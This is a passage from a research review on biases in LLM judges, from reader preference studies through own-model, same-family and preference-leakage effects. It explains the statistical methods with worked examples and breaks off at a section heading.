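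The 69 readers had training in machine learning, and most held a doctorate. Each read about three papers. For each paper, they first rated one version closely, then saw all three versions and chose a favourite. About half the readers knew how each version had been produced, and the others had to guess.

Readers chose the edited version 45% of the time and each alternative 27% to 28% of the time. This looks like a clear hybrid advantage. But readers who knew the source chose the edited version 55% of the time, while those who didn't showed no significant preference. The number of choices in each group, 107 with the source disclosed and 98 without, allows a rough estimate for the second group:

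0.45 × 205 = 92 choices of the edited version in all

0.55 × 107 = 59 of these from readers who knew the source

(92 − 59) / 98 = 34%

Choosing at random among three versions would give each one 33%. The edited version's lead therefore seems to come entirely from readers who knew that a person had written it and a model had edited it.

The ratings show where knowing the source mattered. Readers gave them on a scale from −2 to +2, and these are the estimated averages:

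| Version | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source disclosed | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.82 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Both groups found the model's versions slightly clearer than the human one. Readers who didn't know the source trusted the edited version least, while those who knew it trusted that version most. The differences and the sample were small, and the study does not establish that any of the differences is more than chance. Still, they suggest that people who use models themselves, as all these readers did, can find the label "edited by a model" attractive. One participant wrote that abstracts by authors and LLMs together "seem consistently better" than those by either alone.

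The readers without labels had to judge whether a model had been involved, so they were not an ordinary blind audience either. Their comments show that they looked for signs of AI as well as assessing the writing. They identified the correct version in only 35 of 98 cases (36%). A third group that read the abstracts without labels and without having to guess would be a better check on an AI judge.

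Readers seemed less likely to prefer a text they had read closely. They later chose the first version they had rated only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The researchers rotated which version came first, so this shouldn't have favoured any of the three. The result suggests that a quick comparison and a careful reading can lead to different preferences.

Readers saw only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could tell whether an abstract was clear but couldn't check it against the paper's results. Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM summaries tended to exaggerate scientific findings, and a reader in this experiment might have mistaken an exaggeration for a strong result.

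### Scientific passages

In Miletić and Falk (2026), *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers who did not know which passages were AI-edited preferred the edited ones, at least for some qualities. Miletić and Falk collected ten prompts that colleagues and students used to improve their own writing, such as a request to polish a text, and had GPT-3.5 apply them to passages from 2022 papers on language technology. Twenty researchers in that field each compared 20 pairs of original and edited passages, and two people read each pair.

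The edited version led on every quality. Averages could range from 0 (no preference) to 2 (a strong preference for one version). The last column uses the effect size to roughly estimate the share of ratings that would favour the edited version, assuming the ratings follow a normal distribution.

| Quality | Average lead of the edited version | Effect size | Approximate share favouring it |
|---|---|---|---|
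| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 | 65% |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 54% |

The lead in trustworthiness was not quite statistically significant. The average preferences on trust and authenticity were small, but readers disagreed, with some clearly favouring the human passages and others strongly preferring the edited ones.

The way Miletić and Falk chose the pairs probably made the edits look better than typical ones. From 3,000 pairs, they took the 300 whose two versions differed most, then selected 200 by hand and dropped those with obvious faults. Readers still preferred the human passage in a substantial share of cases.

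Five of the twenty readers gave interviews after the study and were generally negative about LLM writing, although the ratings overall favoured it. These five may not be typical, but opinions about AI writing seem to be a poor guide to what people choose when they don't know the source.

The two studies of academic text conflict less than they appear to. In both, blind readers rated the edited text higher for clarity, although the difference for abstracts may be due to chance. Readers in the abstract study also picked an overall favourite, and they did not choose the edited version more often than the original. Some complained that it still lacked numbers, which a model can't supply by rewording an abstract that has none.

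### People editing model drafts

People can also work in the opposite order, editing a model's draft to make it their own. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, where 81 people worked on texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it.

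The researchers used a program to measure how similar the texts were in style. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the participant's own style, but they remained closer to model text than to what the same person had written alone, by 1.43 standard deviations. Edited drafts from different people also resembled one another more than unassisted texts from different people did.

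Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, because participants never wrote both an edited and an unassisted version of the same piece. A person's vows may differ from their apology letter even without a model. But task differences wouldn't easily explain why different people's edited texts were so alike.

The participants felt that their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. A judge that favours model style could therefore reward a text that its author considers their own.

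Only the writers rated these texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether other readers would like them. Baumler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) that used outside readers. Expert writers removed clichés and awkward phrasing from model text and added detail, and creative writing experts preferred the edited version to the original. This shows that a person can improve a model's draft, but not that the edited draft is better than what the same expert would have written from scratch.

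### Short stories and the author's name

In the largest reader study here, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one story, written either by a person or by ChatGPT. They led half the participants to believe that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the real author. *Bot or not*, the preprint of the study, reports that readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. Readers also gave any story higher ratings when they believed that a person had written it.

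Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that 1,682 readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The readers were not blind, since every story was labelled as written by a human or by AI. But both labels appeared on both kinds of story, so they can't explain why the AI stories did better. The labels do explain which stories rated highest, since The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the top ratings went to AI stories that readers attributed to a person.

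MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that there were only six stories. The large number of readers makes the ratings of those six precise, but the result is less general than that number suggests, because a different set of human authors might have beaten ChatGPT.

The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes an earlier study, by Chu and Liu in 2024. In that study, by contrast, readers found AI versions of stories less engaging than human versions of the same stories. An AI label lowered the ratings of both versions. Models may have improved between the two studies, or the difference may come from the particular stories. In an article for Down To Earth, researchers suggested that human writers vary their style more, which creates a richer experience, and that prompting models for more variety might help.

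Readers penalise text labelled as AI-written more consistently than they prefer either human or AI text. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people rated creative writing lower after learning that AI had written all or part of it. This effect was difficult to reduce. By contrast, the machine learning researchers liked abstracts more when they knew a model had edited them. An abstract mainly conveys information, so its readers may care less about who wrote it.

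### Readers' expertise

The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which writing experts and everyday readers compared stories by people and models. When the model had only simple instructions, the experts favoured the human stories, while many everyday readers preferred the model's. After the researchers trained the model on authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing for both style and quality.

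The experts' objection weakened when the style changed, so they were probably objecting to the way models write by default. The results also make it harder to use human readers as a standard, because an AI judge that preferred the first set of model stories would have agreed with many everyday readers and disagreed with the experts. Whether that is a bias depends on whose taste the judge is supposed to represent.

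Expertise in a subject seems to affect readers' preferences differently from expertise in writing. The researchers who compared scientific passages knew their field well and still found the edited versions clearer. They were judging how easily they could follow familiar material, and a model's usual style may suit that purpose better than it suits fiction.

Reading a lot of fiction may not be enough to make someone an expert in this sense. When participants in the Villanova study tried to pick the human story from a pair, they were right 40% to 52% of the time, depending on the experiment. Experience with AI helped them, but familiarity with fiction didn't. Recognising the author is a different skill from judging quality, though, and the advice raters preferred model text even though they often recognised it.

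*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) also found no significant link between reading habits and preference, but it had only 20 readers, too few to detect any but a very strong link. They read two stories by GPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, and rated the AI stories slightly higher. They also preferred AI stories more often, but a reader choosing at random would pick one of the two AI stories two thirds of the time.

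### Where readers and AI judges agree

The studies of advice, abstracts and scientific passages did not have an AI judge rate the same texts, so they allow only an indirect comparison between human readers and AI judges. The 200 pairs of scientific passages would be good material for a direct test. Readers preferred the edited version for clarity in roughly 65% of ratings, and an AI judge's ratings of the same pairs could be compared with that figure.

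The evidence that human readers agree with AI judges is strongest for clarity and structure. Readers found model advice clearer than Reddit comments and edited passages clearer than the originals, and some who commented on the edited abstracts praised their organisation. An AI judge that scores such text higher for clarity is probably responding at least partly to something people also value, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect of polishing on AI reviewers' scores to bias.

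Agreement on clarity doesn't extend to every choice. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the sellers' product descriptions, while the models preferred GPT-4's. In a small sample from *LLM-REVAL*, annotators leaned towards the human-written papers in the pairs where the AI reviewer most favoured the model-written ones. In both cases, readers had to decide what the text said about a product or a piece of research, which depends only partly on clear prose.

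AI judges and people also differ on creativity. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study scored model stories higher than human ones on all eleven qualities, while people rated the two about equally. *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that creativity ratings from GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched human ratings poorly. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better. But experts and everyday readers also disagree about fiction, so even a much better judge could not match both.

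## Own-model, same-family and shared preferences

A shared preference for model text, same-family preference and self-preference can all lead a judge to choose model text, but they need different remedies. A company could avoid self-preference by using another model as the judge, but this would not remove a preference that all models share. Researchers can separate these effects by having several models both write and judge.

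### Separating writers from judges

Suppose several models each write texts, and each then judges all of those texts against human ones. The results form a table with one cell for every pair of writer and judge. Żatuchin describes the cells with this equation:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i=j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is how often judge j chooses writer i's text over the human text, and μ is the general level across the table. The writer's general appeal, a_i, is how much more or less often judges choose its text than other models' text, and b_j is the judge's general leaning towards model text. The bracket equals 1 when the writer and the judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, the extra preference that a and b don't explain. The last term, e_ij, is whatever is left over.

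Here is an invented example with three models:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Text by B | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Text by C | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Every judge chooses model text most of the time. Judges A, B and C all choose A's text more often than the other models' text, so A's preference for its own text looks like a shared preference rather than self-preference.

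When every model both writes and judges, γ is the average of the cells where a model judges itself, minus the average of the rest:

own text: (90 + 75 + 60) / 3 = 75

other models' text: (85 + 80 + 80 + 70 + 70 + 65) / 6 = 75

γ = 75 − 75 = 0

The subtraction cancels out the general effects of each writer and judge, because each appears once in the first average and twice in the second. If every judge gave its own text 9 extra points, the first average would rise to 84 and γ would be 9 points. Because γ is an average, one model's preference for its own text can offset another's tendency to mark its own text down.

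A simpler comparison, of one judge's verdicts on different writers, can confuse the judge's preference with good writing, as with Judge A. Comparing different judges on the same writer avoids that problem but does not remove each judge's general leaning. Judge A chooses A's text 90% of the time and the other two judges average 82.5%, a gap of 7.5 points even though γ is zero.

### The product, paper and film choices

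In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the same five models wrote and judged the texts. Żatuchin used the study's public records of 21,828 valid choices to calculate the own-model premium for each kind of item.

| Item | Judges choosing their own text | Judges choosing other models' text | Premium (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
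| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium for a judge's own model has a 95% interval of −0.8 to +4.6 points. The judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so a preference for their own model could explain only a small part of that gap.

The result doesn't rule out a small premium. Żatuchin estimates that the pooled data had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so one of 1 or 2 points could easily have been missed. A larger premium is hardest to rule out for films, where the interval reaches 12.1 points. The models wrote the film summaries from memory, so a judge may have remembered the same plot details as it did when writing and found its own summary more accurate. Nobody has tested this explanation.

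The p-values come from a permutation test. If models don't favour their own text, it shouldn't matter which judge is treated as the writer's own. Żatuchin matched the five judges to the five writers in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. In the pooled data, 17 of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large as the true matching did, so the p-value is 17/120, or 0.14. With three models there are only six possible matchings, so even a perfectly consistent premium could not give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

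Żatuchin also analysed the 21,828 choices as independent evidence, which put the pooled premium almost four standard errors above zero and would have led to a different conclusion. But all the choices in a cell share the same writer and judge. If GPT-3.5 tends to reject Mixtral's film summaries, for example, that one tendency affects hundreds of choices. The cells varied about four times as much as chance in the individual choices would predict, so the number of models limits the evidence far more than the number of choices does. Żatuchin estimates that a five-model study with 200 choices per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points. Collecting 3,000 choices per cell would raise that to 85%, as would using eight models with 200 choices per cell.

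Position bias could have hidden judges' preference for their own text if they relied on position more when that text was in the pair. On product descriptions, position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when its own text was in the pair, compared with 26% when other judges read the same descriptions. As a result, Llama seemed to choose its own text 19.5 points less often than the other judges did, but among pairs decided by content, it chose its own text 1.9 points more often. Mixtral seemed to favour its own text by 12.1 points, but the difference shrank to 0.2 points among pairs decided by content.

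The public records allow this check for only four combinations of writer and item type. On average across these, judges chose their own text about 2.5 points less often than other judges chose it, whether or not Żatuchin excluded pairs in which position decided the choice. Position therefore distorted individual results but neither created nor hid a general preference for a judge's own text, though four comparisons are weak evidence for this.

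Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that whether models share preferences bears on its business. If they all do, a brand can write one text for all of them. The calculations use public data, so others can check them. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, which is a more important limit than the business interest.

### Evidence of an own-model premium elsewhere

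A small test on newer models did find that judges favoured their own replies. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply. The same four models then judged whether each of the 200 replies dealt properly with the missing information. The analysis adjusted for each writer's general quality and each judge's leniency, and found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies by about 10 points. Leaving out each model's verdicts on its own replies changed which model seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer.

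The p-value was 0.04, the lowest possible with four models, which allow only 24 matchings. But Afrasyab added this analysis after the original plan. Each developer also had only one model in the test, so the premium could be a preference for the judge's own output or for output from any of its developer's models.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions, giving about 1.3 million scores. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread, then did the same for every writer. All twelve models scored their own captions higher than this adjustment would predict, with or without human captions for reference.

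Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. Its practical size is less clear, because rescaling expresses each preference relative to the spread of the scores, so a tiny difference can look large if judges nearly agree about a writer.

One caption suggests how such a preference might arise. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. A judge that misreads a picture in the same way as the writer will miss the mistake, even if it does not favour the writer's style.

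### Conflicting passages

Żatuchin also applied the equation to data from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and found a much larger premium of +0.148. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered factual questions after reading two conflicting passages, one from Wikipedia and one from a model. In the data Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer.

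Tan and colleagues measured preference on a scale from −1, where the answers always follow the Wikipedia passage, to +1, where they always follow the model's. That scale is twice as wide as one from 0% to 100%, so we halve the +0.148 premium to about 7.4 percentage points to compare it with the others. Models followed their own passages about 80% of the time and other models' passages about 72%.

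This is still larger than the pooled premium of 1.9 points, but the experiment measures something different. The models had to work out an answer from conflicting facts, whereas Laurito and colleagues' judges chose between two pitches for the same item. Each writer-reader pair also had its own set of questions, because the researchers kept only those where the two passages led that reader to different answers. Some of the variation between pairs could therefore come from the questions.

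Model family may also account for much of the effect. Llama 2 7B relied most on passages by the larger Llama 2 13B. When Żatuchin added a term for models of the same family, its estimate was 0.163, compared with 0.203 for the own-model premium. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only two families.

Żatuchin suggests another difference is that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give without it. This is plausible, but such agreement seems to explain little of the own-model premium, at least for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. Tan and colleagues repeated their test using only questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both passages. The published figures for these two models imply a premium of about 6.5 points before this filtering and about 6 points after it.

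The general preference for model passages has more ordinary causes. Model passages resembled the question more closely than the Wikipedia passages did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. The Wikipedia passages were also fragments of about 100 words that often stopped partway through a point. When the researchers cut the model passages similarly, the preference weakened.

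### Same-family preference

Laurito and colleagues' data are of little use for testing same-family preference, because only two of their models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of openly available models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge scored its own answers.

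| Family that wrote the answer | Chosen by the same-family judge | Chosen by the other three judges | Difference (points, from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured answers from their own model family, by 6.7 points on average. A judge's general leaning can't explain this, because every comparison was between two model answers and each judge had to divide its choices between them.

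In the same study, the Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 points compared with the other judges. The simpler comparison, which uses only each judge's own choices, is badly misleading here. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, because it chose Qwen's answers 62% of the time and other families' answers 46% of the time, and the Yi judge look impartial, because it chose Yi's answers and the others about equally often. It doesn't account for the other judges also rating Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

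Most of the judges were sensitive to answer order. In 55% of pairs, the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which probably makes the average of 6.7 points too low. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the same-family advantage was 21 points, but more of these pairs came from the Qwen judge than from the less consistent Gemma judge. The overall average also depended heavily on Qwen, and fell to 3.7 points without it as a judge.

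Awuni and colleagues also checked whether familiar wording might help explain the family preference. Judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make a text both easier for a judge to predict and better by that judge's standards.

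Same-family preference also appears in answers that have almost no style, so style can't be the whole explanation for it. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill a gap in each of 3,800 medical statements with a single word or short term, such as "insulin". Nine models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared each judge's marks with those that judges from other families gave to the same answers.

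Four of the five models that wrote answers passed their own more often than unrelated judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also passed answers by other models in their family more often than unrelated judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points less often.

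With answers this short, a more likely explanation is that related models have learned the same facts and make the same mistakes. If both models have learned the same wrong answer, one will give it and the other will mark it correct. The judges had a reference answer, which should have prevented some of these errors.

These differences don't account for each judge's general leniency. A judge that passes more answers from every writer, like Judge A in the invented table, will also pass more from its own family. Philipp and colleagues could subtract this leniency because every judge marked answers from all five writers.

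A judge that passes more of a related model's answers than unrelated judges do may also be right. Gemini 3 Flash did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but its verdicts were closer to those of the study's ten doctors than any other judge's. Some of the unrelated judges may have been too strict. Doctors marked the same answers, so comparing the judges' verdicts with theirs could show whether Gemini 3 Flash was too lenient or the unrelated judges were too strict.

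Models from different developers can also belong to the same family. In Koyama and colleagues' caption study, four models that different organisations built on Qwen tended to favour one another, with nine of their twelve mutual ratings above the expected level. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more such ratings. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors, one of which reuses one of its components and some of its training data. The researchers suggest that shared components and data may explain the preference, but they can't test this where developers keep those details private.

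### Estimating self and family preference together

The equation with γ uses the verdicts of all the judges to work out how good each writer is. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead, and estimated own-model and same-family preference in a single regression. In simplified form:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + own-model term + same-family term

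The own-model term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the same-family term applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. Each judge has its own leniency and its own β, which measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. For example, a judge might have a leniency of 0.45, a β of 0.5 and an own-model term of 0.02. If people score two answers at 0.90 each, this judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.90 and its own answer 0.92.

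Nine models each answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also scored each answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no preference for theirs, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

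The own-model effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.9 and 1. This was about the same as the difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An effect of this size could reverse the order of two models with close scores without changing much else.

Unlike the equation with γ, this method has no term for a writer's general appeal to LLM judges. If every judge scores GPT-4o's writing higher than people do because of its style, the regression will count that excess in GPT-4o's own scores as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people and judges share other biases, such as those for style or length.

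One of their checks largely addresses this concern. They replaced the human scores with scores from an unrelated family of models, which should share any general preference for GPT-4o's style. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers.

Human scores are also noisy, so adjusting for them may not remove all real differences in quality. The remaining differences could explain part of the self-preference of a strong model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are less likely to explain its generous scores for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are older and weaker.

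### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at ICLR 2026, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The teachers then judged these student models in pairs.

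Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and under its own teacher it does a fifth better than that:

(60 − 50) / 50 = 20%

The leakage score is the average of this figure and the other student's. Both teachers judge the same answers, so each student's quality cancels out.

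| Teachers | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. The effect almost disappeared when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. These two may have such similar preferences that neither can favour its own student over the other's, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

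The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When those students trained a further generation of models, the original teachers still favoured the models descended from them, with scores of 19.3% to 22.3%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% with the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Mixing in training data from other sources also weakened the effect, roughly in proportion to the amount.

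When asked directly to recognise their students' answers, the teacher models did about as well as guessing or worse, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers.

Style and formatting seem to be part of what the judges responded to. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Removing style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%. However, any rewriting by the same model makes answers more alike, so some of each drop may come from the rewriting itself rather than the removed feature.

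These experiments compare models with one another, so they don't show how much a related judge would favour model text over human text. Undisclosed relationships between models also make it harder to find an independent judge. An employer might choose a judge from a different company than the model applicants used, but the two could still be related, and developers rarely disclose what they train their models on. If many models were trained on the output of a few popular ones, that could explain some of the preferences that all models seem to share.

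## Tests that hold quality constant

A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. The own-model premium accounts for this by using the other judges' verdicts as a proxy for quality. Other researchers have tried to hold quality constant more directly, for instance by using questions with correct answers or pairing answers of about equal quality.

Raw scores can mislead without controls. When Chae and colleagues had ten judges rate sets of story elements, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and other models' selections 3.79. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The researchers report that the apparent self-preference disappeared once they added controls. A small gap can mislead too. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 showed almost none, but at least 81%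 of each model's ratings were one of two adjacent scores, so they barely distinguished between any of the selections.

### Questions with correct answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. The tasks were maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coding exercises, so the researchers could check every answer. Models that got more answers right also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks.

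To see how much of this preference was warranted, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when its solution was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time, and on multiple-choice questions it did so 73% of the time.

Both figures can be high at once because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs. It chooses its own answer in all 95, and in 4 of the 5 pairs where it is wrong:

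warranted share of its choices = 95 / (95 + 4) = 96%

share of its wrong answers that it still prefers = 4 / 5 = 80%

A judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would have a warranted share of 95%. Qwen's 97% therefore mainly reflects its skill at maths and is weak evidence of how fairly it judges.

The 86% rate is more worrying, but it may not reflect favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again as the judge, and will prefer any answer with the same mistake. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict lowered the rate on both maths and multiple-choice questions, which fits this explanation. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task.

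A related test measured whether models resist good corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the proposed edit fixed it. Across four models, the model that wrote a draft rejected these edits about as often as a fresh model that hadn't written it. The test was too small to rule out effects below about 13 percentage points.

### Votes for other models' wrong answers

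It is hard to say how high the 86% would be without self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may have to guess, and guessing alone would make it choose its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared two votes on the same question. In one, the judge chooses between its own wrong answer and a correct one. In the other, a different model's wrong answer takes the place of the judge's own:

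excess = vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

Each vote is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer. Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | −5 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Average | 50% | 45% | +5 |

The older measure would show this judge preferring its own wrong answers 50% of the time. Most of that comes from the difficulty of the questions, and only 5 percentage points depend on who wrote the answer.

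Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 51% of the original findings, each for one judge on one dataset, stayed statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. Individual results varied widely:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own wrong or inferior answers | Excess (points) | Cases |
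|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Multiple choice | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 35.5% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths | 49.7% | +9.4 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

The 90% figure reflects the flaws of the older measure more than the rarity of self-preference. A judge that guesses on every hard question has no self-preference, yet it would score 50% on the older measure and zero on the new one. Some of the findings that lost significance also came from small samples. Qwen 2.5 7B still had an excess of 9.4 points on maths, but this came from 29 problems and its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

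A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it agrees with the conclusion. If so, it should like another model's answer just as much when that answer makes the same mistake. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers that shared the judge's mistake and got similar but less precise results, so agreement with the conclusion doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining excess.

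The method is weaker for open-ended tasks, where other models had to decide which answer was inferior. Two answers can both lose to a third while one is much worse than the other. If the judge's own losing answers tend to be better than the other losing answers, the judge will seem to favour itself.

### Reference judges and a common style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three models as the standard of quality. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with theirs:

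bias = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives them

Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B's answers had a win rate of 52.3% when Qwen judged, 50.0% when Llama judged and 54.5% when the panel judged. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points. Without the panel's figure, Qwen would look slightly biased towards its own answers, because it rated them higher than Llama did.

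The method assumes that the panel recognises quality. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The panel preferred the larger model in 66% of pairs and the annotators in 63%, so chance alone would produce 54% agreement:

0.66 × 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.37 = 0.54

Agreement on individual pairs was therefore only moderate. The overall win rates were close, though, and those are what the measure uses.

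The measure can also count guessing as bias. Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The measured bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased. But suppose the smallest model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, it will give itself a 50% win rate, which the measure would count as 45 points of bias.

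In another test, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same attractive or humorous style before the judges compared them. The bias of an untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with the attractive style, and Qwen 2.5 7B's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points with the humorous style. Judges therefore seem to respond partly to the style of their own answers, though some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, as in the preference leakage tests.

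Training data had a similar effect. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same conversations, the two had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points when judging each other's answers against their own. The developers' released versions had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points.

### Pairs of equal quality

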